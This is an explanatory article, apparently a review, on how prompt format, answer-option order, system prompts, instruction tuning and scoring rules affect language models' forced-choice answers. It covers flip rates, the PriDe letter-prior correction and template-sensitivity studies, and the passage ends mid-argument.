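# How prompt format, system prompts and instruction tuning change language models' forced-choice judgments

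## What a forced-choice judgment is and how it is read from a model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text: it takes a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Researchers often want to know what judgments a model's output expresses, about morality or politics or the meaning of a word, and a common method is to put a question to it along with a short list of permitted answers. This is a forced choice, a task in which the model must give one of a fixed set of answers. An example:

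> Does a thermostat count as an agent?
> A. Yes
> B. No

Suppose a model answers A, the option that classes thermostats as agents. It may have done so for reasons unrelated to how it classes thermostats. Perhaps A was listed first, the model tends to answer "yes" to nearly everything, an instruction before the question influenced the reply, or the evaluator's rule for extracting a letter picked up something that wasn't an answer. Only experiments can tell these explanations apart.

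### Why evaluators force a choice

Researchers use forced-choice questions mostly because the answers are easy to grade. A program can compare one letter with another, whereas grading a paragraph takes a person or a second model. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, adds that small models early in their training give little useful signal on open-ended tasks, so multiple choice is sometimes the only test that works on them.

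Many people have also answered questions of this kind, so models' answers can be compared with theirs. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it did not, and a model's score depends on the probability it gave to the key each person pressed. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, had roughly 500 people per task rate invented people such as job applicants and prospective tenants, then gave eleven models the same descriptions and rating scales.

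### Judgments without an answer key

The question of which planet is the largest has an answer key, so a model that habitually chooses A loses marks whenever Jupiter is at B, and the evaluator notices. There is no answer key for whether a thermostat is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees, and we need a further principle to decide whether that goal is meaningful.

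*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for agenthood because it only compares a temperature with a setpoint. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, though most people would not. One could use the popular verdict as the answer key and mark A wrong. That would measure the model's agreement with popular opinion, which is worth measuring, but it would not settle how the model applies the concept.

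A response bias is a pull toward a label, word, position or verdict that does not depend on what the question is about. When there is no answer key, it looks just like an opinion. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models, none newer than 2024, on 138 scenarios. Each scenario asked whether an insurance policy covered a loss, given how ordinary speakers would understand a word in the policy. On the plain yes/no version of the question, three models gave the same verdict for all 138 scenarios. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, always answered that the loss was not covered. Someone who had asked it only whether a GPS unit is a car "accessory" would have seen what looked like a considered reading of the word. The other two always answered that the loss was covered, which matched the human majority in 84 of the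 138 scenarios (61%).

What the evaluator is after is the stance: the part of a model's answers that follows the content of the question across equivalent forms.

Survey researchers first identified response biases in people, who tend to agree with statements regardless of content, favour options because of their position in a list, and give answers they expect others to approve of. These patterns do not simply carry over to language models. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no".

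### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single letters from a fixed vocabulary. After reading the question it computes a number, the logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token likelier to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

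p(A) = exp(z_A) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_A is the logit of the token A, and the sum is over the tokens v being compared. In an invented example, A has a logit of 2.00 and B has a logit of 1.15. Then exp(2.00) is 7.39, exp(1.15) is 3.16, and A gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.16), or about 70%. Only the gap of 0.85 matters, so logits of 12.00 and 11.15 would give the same result.

That calculation ignores the rest of the vocabulary, whereas *JET* (2026) keeps every token in the denominator. If all the other tokens add 2.64 to the sum, A has a raw probability of 56% and B of 24%, with 20% going elsewhere. If they add 200, A has 3.5% and B 1.5%, so the model will almost certainly write something other than either letter, but the two-way comparison is still 70 to 30. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) therefore treats such a two-way figure as a relative preference between two candidates, not as a calibrated probability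 over all possible answers. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used models to predict human moves in bargaining and other games, and dropped any pair of models in which either one put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the permitted words.

We also can't tell from the 70% alone what produced it. A model with no preference about thermostats would give the same result if it favoured the label A by 0.85 logits on every question.

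### Three readouts

A readout is the rule that turns a model's output into a recorded answer. The quickest is the first-token readout, which records the answer label with the highest next-token probability. It needs one pass through the model and no written reply.

Reading a judgment from token probabilities also requires deciding which tokens count. A letter with a space in front of it is usually a different token from the bare letter. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is entry 35 and "D" with a leading space is entry 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the choice between the two forms shifted accuracy by as much as 11%. Purushothama and colleagues, whose answers were words, added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES". In the thermostat question, the letter A is also the English article, so a model about to write "A thermostat is not an agent" puts probability on A, which can be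 mistaken for a choice of option A.

The first-token readout records A whether A's probability is 70% or 51%. If an evaluator instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and A has 70% and B the remaining 30%, a hundred runs would produce about 70 As and 30 Bs. Weeber and colleagues sampled 200 replies to each description in this way.

String probability, the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence, lets evaluators compare sentences without asking the model a question. They calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it, or equivalently by adding their logarithms. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared pairs such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" as replies to the question of whom Phil gave a book to.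 These two sentences differ only in stress. Sentences that express concept judgments rarely match this closely. "A thermostat is an agent" and "A thermostat is not an agent" differ in length, and longer strings tend to have lower probabilities. They also differ in how often people have a reason to write them, which is not the same as how many people believe them.

A related method keeps the question but drops the letters, and scores the text of each answer as a continuation. To offset the penalty on longer answers, evaluators commonly divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does. The choice between scoring letters and scoring answer texts can greatly change measured accuracy. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) averaged over 22 models and found 63.6% accuracy with letters against 40.1% with answer texts on MMLU, a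 benchmark of academic questions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene, letters gave 34.4% and answer texts 70.8%. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so we can tell which method was more accurate on each. The thermostat question has no key, so if the two methods gave different answers, we couldn't choose between them this way.

The remaining readout is parsed text, in which the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the program takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid letter. Otherwise, it searches the lines from the end for a letter standing alone, and if it finds none, it takes the first character, whatever it is. On the thermostat question, this rule would record a reply that opened with "A thermostat is not an agent" as A, meaning yes. Weeber and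 colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting only replies that contained a single clear choice and discarding the rest.

Evaluators can also let the model reason in writing before it answers. In that case the first token merely begins the reasoning, and its probability no longer measures the final answer. (Even without reasoning, the first token and the written answer sometimes disagree.)

Evaluators cannot always choose the readout, because companies with closed models often do not release logits. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranked probabilities for open models and parsed text for closed ones. A table that compares open and closed models may therefore also reflect differences in readout.

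### What the model receives

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token of text. Put a question to it and it continues the document, which may or may not involve an answer. QSTN's *Guide*, the manual of a software package for giving questionnaires to models, has a nice demonstration with a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The question was how it would most enjoy spending a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. The model carried on with the survey form: "Each option is answered by a percentage". Once the prompt ended with the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket, the continuation was "A". So a base-model prompt for the thermostat looks like a page from a quiz, broken off where the answer belongs:

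```
Question: Does a thermostat count as an agent?
A. Yes
B. No
Answer:
```

This works unevenly. Weeber and colleagues ended their base-model prompts with "My response number is" and still had to discard between 6.7% and 77.4% of replies on their four survey tasks, depending on the model and the task. They discarded between 0 and 13.7% of replies from the instruction-tuned models. When three-quarters of the replies are discarded, there is little reason to assume that the rest are typical of what the model would have answered.

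An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Instruction tuning is one part of post-training, which covers all training after next-token pretraining. Post-training also includes preference training, which uses people's choices between replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens. The model receives a conversation as one long string, in which special tokens mark the system, user and assistant parts in a fixed pattern called the chat template.

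In chat form, the thermostat question begins with a system message, "You are a helpful assistant.", followed by a user message, "Does a thermostat count as an agent? A. Yes B. No. Reply with one letter." Markers open and close each message. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. If the evaluator omits this last marker, some models continue writing the user's message instead.

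The markers differ between models, even between two chat models built on the same base. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the layouts of five instruction-tuned models, one of which uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant" where others have special tokens. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make a model drastically worse. This complicates comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models, because the training and the prompt layout usually change together. Shapira and colleagues dealt with this by also giving plain text to the tuned models and the chat template to the base models.

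The system prompt is the set of instructions placed before the user's message, usually by the developer or the client software. An evaluator can send one without knowing it. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two model families, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. The software that converts text into tokens inserts "You are a helpful assistant" by default for Dream-7B, but inserts no system message for LLaDA-8B. Someone who uses a model through a company's app gets the company's system prompt, and often its setting for how long the model reasons. The client, the system prompt and the reasoning setting together make up the access configuration.

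### Answer prefixes and suggested answers

Researchers use "answer cue" for two unrelated things. One is the answer prefix, words such as "Answer:" that end the prompt or begin the reply and lead into the answer. In the base-model prompt above, it is the last line. In a chat prompt, it can come after the marker that opens the assistant's message, so that the model continues a reply that has already begun; Pasternak used "My answer is" there. The prefix is meant to make the verdict the next token, so that a first-token readout can record it. Purushothama and colleagues chose "Final answer is:" because it did this well in trial runs.

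A suggested answer is content in the prompt that favours one option, such as "I think it is B". The prefix "Answer:" appears to favour neither yes nor no, but a longer prefix can become a suggestion. "The answer is clearly" implies that the question is settled, and "Yes, because" gives the answer. When a paper reports that a cue changed a model's answers, the meaning of the finding depends on whether the cue made the model answer in the required format or named an option.

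### Changes of form and changes of meaning

Listing "No" before "Yes", replacing A and B with 1 and 2, or adding a blank line changes only the form of the thermostat question, so it should not change the judgment. If the evaluator swaps the options so that A labels "No", and A gets 70% again, the model's answer has changed from "Yes" to "No". The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when the options are reordered. A model that gives the same letter whichever option it labels shows position lock. The standard precaution is counterbalancing, which means asking each question with every option in every position equally often. Pasternak, for instance, ran each forced choice in both orders and added up the log-probabilities to decide which sentence the model preferred.

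Other edits change the question, so a change in the answer is not a sign of instability. The question changes if "agent" becomes "moral agent", if the thermostat is described as learning the household's habits, or if a system prompt reserves the word "agent" for beings with beliefs. If agency depends on a frame, as Abel and colleagues argue, then supplying a frame may properly change the answer, and it would be more worrying if a model's answer never changed.

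Evaluators need to convert replies to negated questions before comparing them with the others, because a model with a steady stance must reverse its answer when the question is negated. One of the nine question forms that Purushothama and colleagues used asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, so they translated every reply into "covered" or "not covered". With many other rewordings, it is harder to tell whether the question has stayed the same. "Does a thermostat count as an agent?" arguably invites a looser standard than "Is a thermostat an agent?", and an evaluator who treats the two as equivalent is making a disputable claim about English.

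## Reordered answer options: 41 models on 12 benchmarks

The first close studies of reordered answer options used questions with answer keys, where researchers could also see how the order affected accuracy.

### Order sensitivity and letter preferences

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, both OpenAI models, on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the correct answer to find the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On three-option logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 97.3% in the most helpful orders and 84.2% in the most harmful ones. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 98.7% and 24.6%. Because they chose the orders separately for each question, the gap between best and worst roughly measures the share of questions that some order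 can turn from right to wrong. Randomly reshuffling a whole test would change a score by far less than InstructGPT's 74-point gap.

The researchers conjectured that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and a preference for certain positions decides between them. For example, one order-sensitive question asked what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and its leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This evidence would be stronger with a matching figure for the questions whose answers didn't change with order, since some models say yes to nearly everything.

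In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and attributed their sensitivity to answer order mainly to the option letters. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B, a base model from Meta, scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original layout, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

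The letter A normally labels the first option, so a preference for A looks the same as a preference for the first position. To separate them, the team shuffled the labels (B, D, A, C, for instance) and, in another test, removed them. They measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, using the standard deviation across letters. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. They concluded that the letters themselves bias the answers, though in several models, including Llama-30B, much of the variation remained without labels. For the open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the answer texts, so the scoring method changed along with the labels. On legal questions, however, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter. Which matters more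 apparently depends on the model and the task.

### PriDe: dividing out the letter preference

Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order did not help (the unevenness went from 5.5 to 6.1), so Zheng and colleagues corrected the probabilities instead. Their method, PriDe, treats the probability of a letter as a product:

p(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × preference(option shown at that letter)

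The prior is the model's pull toward a letter whatever it labels. The preference concerns the option's content, and PriDe assumes that it stays the same in every order. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation, so that each option appears once at each letter.
2. For each question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every option has contributed once to every letter's average, so the contents cancel out of the comparison, and a softmax over the averages gives the prior.
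3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

If A gets 70% in the thermostat question when it labels "Yes" and 60% when it labels "No", the model picks A both times. The averaging in step 2 gives √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.648 for A and √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.346 for B, so the prior is about 65% for A and 35% for B. Dividing out this prior gives "Yes" 55.5% in both orders, a slight preference that the model's bias toward A had hidden.

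For most questions, however, PriDe uses the average prior from *other* questions. Suppose that average is 75% for A. In the first order, B now scores 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and A scores 0.70/0.75 = 0.93, so the answer is "No". In the second order, B scores 1.6 and A scores 0.8, so the answer is "Yes". The corrected answers favor B instead of A, and they still depend on the order.

PriDe needs no answer key, but it does need probabilities, and some hosted models return only text. Zheng and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities by sampling 100 answers, which works but costs a lot more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, therefore overstates the problem a little when it argues that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for such models.

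### How often answers flip, and where they land

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) combined the work on order with the work on letters. They ran 41 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options, though they didn't run every model on every benchmark. They asked each question once per rotation of the options and used the first-token readout.

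One question was which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when A labelled "heat". This counts as a flip because the content it chose changed, even though the letter stayed the same.

If the chosen content stays the same, the answers to a four-option question land once on A, once on B, once on C and once on D. A stable question therefore cannot make the overall letter counts uneven. Let FL be the flip rate, K the number of options, f the share of all answers that land on a given letter, and g the same share among the flipping questions only. Then, for every letter:

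f = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g

Subtracting the even share 1/K from both sides gives:

f − 1/K = FL × (g − 1/K)

Every letter's deviation from the even share thus shrinks by the same factor, FL, when we go from the flipping questions to all of them. The standard deviation across letters shrinks by that factor too:

SD(f) = FL × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(f) the pooled standard deviation and SD(g) the positional skew. The pooled standard deviation is a common kind of bias score, and this identity shows that it combines how often answers change with how unevenly the changed answers are spread across positions.

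Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions in four rotations, which makes 400 answers per model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 20 | 40 |
| Where their answers fall (A/B/C/D) | 55/15/15/15% | 40/20/20/20% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Answers from flipping questions | 44/12/12/12 | 64/32/32/32 |
| Answers from stable questions | 80/80/80/80 | 60/60/60/60 |
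| All answers | 124/92/92/92 | 124/92/92/92 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The letter counts are identical, yet the second model changes its answer on twice as many questions.

This matters when a study reports only letter shares. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave several models crisis scenarios with five options, shuffled on every run. In the escalation scenarios, 22.1% of 29,580 answers from Anthropic's Claude landed on A, where an even spread would give 20%. Chance cannot explain the excess, but the standard deviation of the pooled letter shares is only about 0.011. If every question whose answer changes with option order always went to the same letter, those questions would have a standard deviation of 0.4, and a flip rate of about 3% would produce the observed 0.011, but if different questions favored different letters and the effects mostly cancelled,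 the flip rate could be close to 100%.

The identity is exact only when every option appears equally often at every position. With four random orders per question, the product typically missed the pooled figure by about a sixth. A single fixed order is worse, because the test's own layout can then look like a bias in the model taking it. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that models writing multiple-choice questions place the correct answer unevenly, with Llama models favouring A and Gemini models B and C. If a model wrote the test, counting the letters chosen in the original order may therefore measure where that model put the correct answers.

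Testing only rotations also misses some flips, so the resulting flip rate is a minimum. For the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all the orders.

### Which models and questions flipped

More accurate models flipped less often. Across all pairs of a model and a benchmark, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.95 for flip rate but only −0.33 for skew. Part of the flip-rate correlation is arithmetic, because every question on which a model flips includes at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 20% of them. This limit doesn't constrain flip rates on four-option benchmarks where accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation there was still −0.88. On two-option benchmarks, the limit alone could account for the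 whole association. Many concept judgments are yes/no questions, so a low flip rate on them may not indicate a competent model.

Models were more likely to flip on questions where their two leading options had similar probabilities. In pairs of one flipping and one stable question from the same model and benchmark, the flipping question had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The figure was 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the relation doesn't only reflect accuracy. This supports the part of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty, although a correlation does not show that uncertainty causes the flips.

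Ok and colleagues used PriDe to estimate each letter prior on 5% of the questions, then measured the skew on the rest. On four-option benchmarks, answers that changed when the options were reordered were skewed toward letters with higher prior probability. The typical cosine between the skew and the prior was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The cosine fell to −0.10 when the researchers scrambled the letters of the prior.

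A letter preference may not carry over even to another copy of the same model. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. The original model answered D 40% of the time, and the rounded copy answered A 78% of the time.

The main results of Ok and colleagues combine base and post-trained models, but an appendix pairs base models with their post-trained releases. All of these models received the same plain quiz-style prompt, with no system prompt. The post-trained releases usually flipped their answers less often, but their remaining flips were sometimes more lopsided. In about one in six of the pairs where both measures clearly changed, the pooled standard deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. Comparing only the pooled standard deviations would suggest that post-training made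 those models more sensitive to order, even though their answers changed less often.

None of the 41 models is near today's frontier. Ok and colleagues also tried three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, and for these they sent one of the orders twice:

| Model | Answer changed on an identical prompt | Answer changed on a reordered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
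| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model whose answers clearly changed more often when the options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated. Its flip rate over four rotations was 34.2%, all of which would have looked like sensitivity to order without the repeated prompt as a control. Evaluators who sample replies need the same control.

### Correcting the letters or combining two orders

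The main alternative to prior correction combines answers from several orders. Ok and colleagues tested a version taken from *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024). They asked the question in one order and in its reverse, multiplied each option's two probabilities, and chose the option with the largest product. In the thermostat example, "Yes" gets 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 and "No" gets 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, so the answer is "Yes".

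With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C. This cancels any preference that favors one end of the list as much as it disfavors the other, such as one that rises or falls steadily from A to D. It does not cancel a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, because an option at A moves to D and keeps its advantage.

The table gives average results on benchmarks with at least three options. Ok and colleagues also moved all the correct answers to each letter in turn, as Zheng and colleagues had done. The "accuracy range" is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters.

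| | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that stop flipping | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that start flipping | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Change in skew (geometric average) | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range (16.7 points uncorrected) | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Change in accuracy, points | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share always wrong, points | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

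PriDe and the reversal product do about equally well on the accuracy range. But PriDe left nearly as many flips as before and mostly changed where the flipping answers landed, as in the thermostat example with the badly fitting prior. The reversal product removed many flips, though about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping ended up with a consistently wrong answer. It also made rankings steadier. Without correction, 15.4% of model pairs swapped places on a benchmark depending on the option order. The reversal product lowered this to 10.6%, while PriDe left it at 15.4%.

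Training can also make a model less sensitive to option order. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (a different team from the one behind PriDe), rewarded models for choosing the same content in every order. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of paired comparisons with the same verdict in both orders rose from 25.2% to 88.0% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of data reached 80.6%. Training for consistency may produce a better judge, but it can't be used to find out an existing model's judgment because it changes the model.

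### Questions without a correct answer

The thermostat question has no answer key. We can still calculate flip rate, skew and the letter prior for it, but we can't measure accuracy or tell whether a model has settled on a right or a wrong option.

Losing that distinction does less harm for concept judgments than one might expect. When the reversal product settled a question on a wrong option, that option had already been the model's most frequent choice across the orders about 90% of the time. On a factual question that is a stable error, but for an evaluator who wants the model's stance on thermostats, the most frequent choice is roughly the right answer to record. The report should still include the flip rate from before the combination, because the combined answer doesn't show how much the separate answers varied. With two options, the combined answer cannot flip at all, because there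 are only two orders and the product is the same whichever comes first.

The meaning of a flip also depends on the question. A flipped answer about a radiator reflects uncertainty about a fact, whereas "Yes" and "No" may be nearly tied for a thermostat because the case is borderline. The flip is then a fair indication that the model has no firm stance.

Recent models still differ widely in how much the order of options affects their answers. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B gave almost the same answers in either order, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B changed the winner on nearly half of the decisive pairs. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models that it tested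 as judges of paired responses. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model that shows no position bias when judging responses may still change its stated preferences when the options are reordered.

A model's lean toward one position can also change with the subject. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of statements for two political science studies. Its flip rates were similar (8.8% and 8.5%), but it leaned toward the second statement in one study and had hardly any lean in the other. Identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, so noise accounts for little of the flipping. An evaluator who wants to correct for a letter or position preference should therefore estimate it on the concept questions themselves rather than on a benchmark.

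Option order seems to affect answers more when the options form a scale than when they are unordered categories. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested direct-decision models, which return a choice without writing a reply, with the options in two random orders. The answers matched on at least 95.6% of questions with unordered categories, but on only 58.1% to 78.0% of questions with a scale. Average accuracy changed by less than a point. Reordering can also change whether a model abstains by choosing an "unclear" option. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using one fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, but responses to 7.8% of the questions switched between an abstention and an answer when the options were reordered.

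A model can have a flip rate of zero and still have a strong response bias. If it picks "No" wherever that option appears, whether the question is about thermostats, dogs or people, its answer never flips and there is no position skew to correct. Reordering cannot reveal this bias, because every order contains the same "No". To detect it, an evaluator has to change the content of the questions and include cases that should get a different answer.

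## Reworded and reformatted prompts: is the model unstable or the scoring?

After dealing with the order of the options, an evaluator still has to choose the instruction's wording and punctuation and how to label the options. Some researchers have found that such choices change a model's measured accuracy by tens of points. Others argue that the models are fairly steady and that crude scoring rules cause most of the variation. This matters for the thermostat question because an evaluator can fix a bad scoring rule, but a model has no firm stance to measure if its verdict depends on a colon.

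### Formats that differ in punctuation and spacing

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a small grammar that generates prompt formats. Each field in a format has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can vary the separators, the spacing, the capitalisation of the descriptors and the numbering of the options. It never swaps a descriptor for a synonym, so "Passage:" and "PASSAGE -" count as equivalent but "Passage:" and "Text:" do not.

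The models worked through 53 forced-choice tasks. Every prompt included one or five solved examples in the same format as the question. For each task, the team drew ten equivalent formats at random, measured accuracy under each, and calculated the spread:

spread = accuracy in the best format − accuracy in the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B differences reached 76 points. Adding formats can widen the spread but can't narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks, so spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are not comparable.

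Testing hundreds of formats on every question takes a lot of computation, so the team also wrote a search procedure. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it draws one plausible accuracy per format from these estimates, then tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format this way and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats, the median spread for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

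Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. The 7.5-point median spread comes from ranking the permitted answers by probability, which always yields a valid answer. The other method, exact prefix matching, checks whether the model's written output begins with the correct answer, and it gave a median spread of between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Part of the extra spread probably came from outputs that matched no permitted answer. The share of outputs that matched a permitted answer, right or wrong, correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for the Llama models and at 0.93 or more for the Falcon models.

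One pair of formats gave opposite results under the two scoring rules. The task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Under probability ranking, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. Under prefix matching, accuracy for what appears to be the same pair was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. If both results come from the same model, neither format is better in itself, and the 78-point gap depends on the scoring rule as much as on the colons.

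### DOVE: 6,552 prompts for each question

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of the prompt together: six styles of option label, seven separators between options, six option orders, thirteen phrasings of the instruction, and the presence or absence of solved examples. These combine into 6,552 prompts per question. Five small open models produced about 250 million answers to 7,800 questions, which were again multiple choice.

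To isolate one feature, the researchers averaged over all the others. For example, they measured the effect of using Greek letters as labels by the average accuracy over every prompt that used them. On this measure, rephrasing the instruction changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points. Adding solved examples reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

The paper's most dramatic result is that OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This is weak evidence about wording, because the option orders in DOVE include one that always puts the correct answer first and one that always puts it last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% on one and 0% on the other, regardless of how the instruction was worded.

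Scoring could also have contributed. Habba and colleagues compared each written reply with the options and recorded the one closest in meaning, so a reply that discussed several options might count as a choice the model hadn't made.

### Twelve templates, scored twice

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring explanation directly. They gave seven instruction-tuned models six benchmarks, each in twelve templates. Three of the benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and GPQA Diamond) are forced-choice tests of science knowledge. The other three ask for free answers, with NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on mathematics problems and SimpleQA on short facts. The forced-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested reply format, but all listed the options in the same order, so the results don't measure the order effects described in the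 previous section.

For the forced choices, the original scoring compared the probabilities of the options. In the alternative, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the written reply alongside the correct answer and decided whether they matched. The largest change was for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge. With the original scoring, its accuracy ran from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the scorer, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a remaining range of 0.17, which must be a slip, since twelve scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 0.025.)

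Probabilities could be misleading here. For example, one template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The most likely first token is presumably "I", and the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may have little to do with the letter the model writes four words later.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, also improved. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

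Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the order was always the same. With four models, two templates that differ only in swapping two neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.8. The last column comes from human graders, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates.

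| Benchmark | Rank correlation, original scoring | Rank correlation, model as scorer | Questions with all 12 answers right or all 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH is a useful control because its original scoring rule already simplifies expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent. Scoring with a model instead made almost no difference. So the problem is crude rules, and a careful rule can work as well as a model.

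Hua and colleagues take the last column as further evidence that templates hardly matter. I̶t̶ can also support a less comfortable reading.

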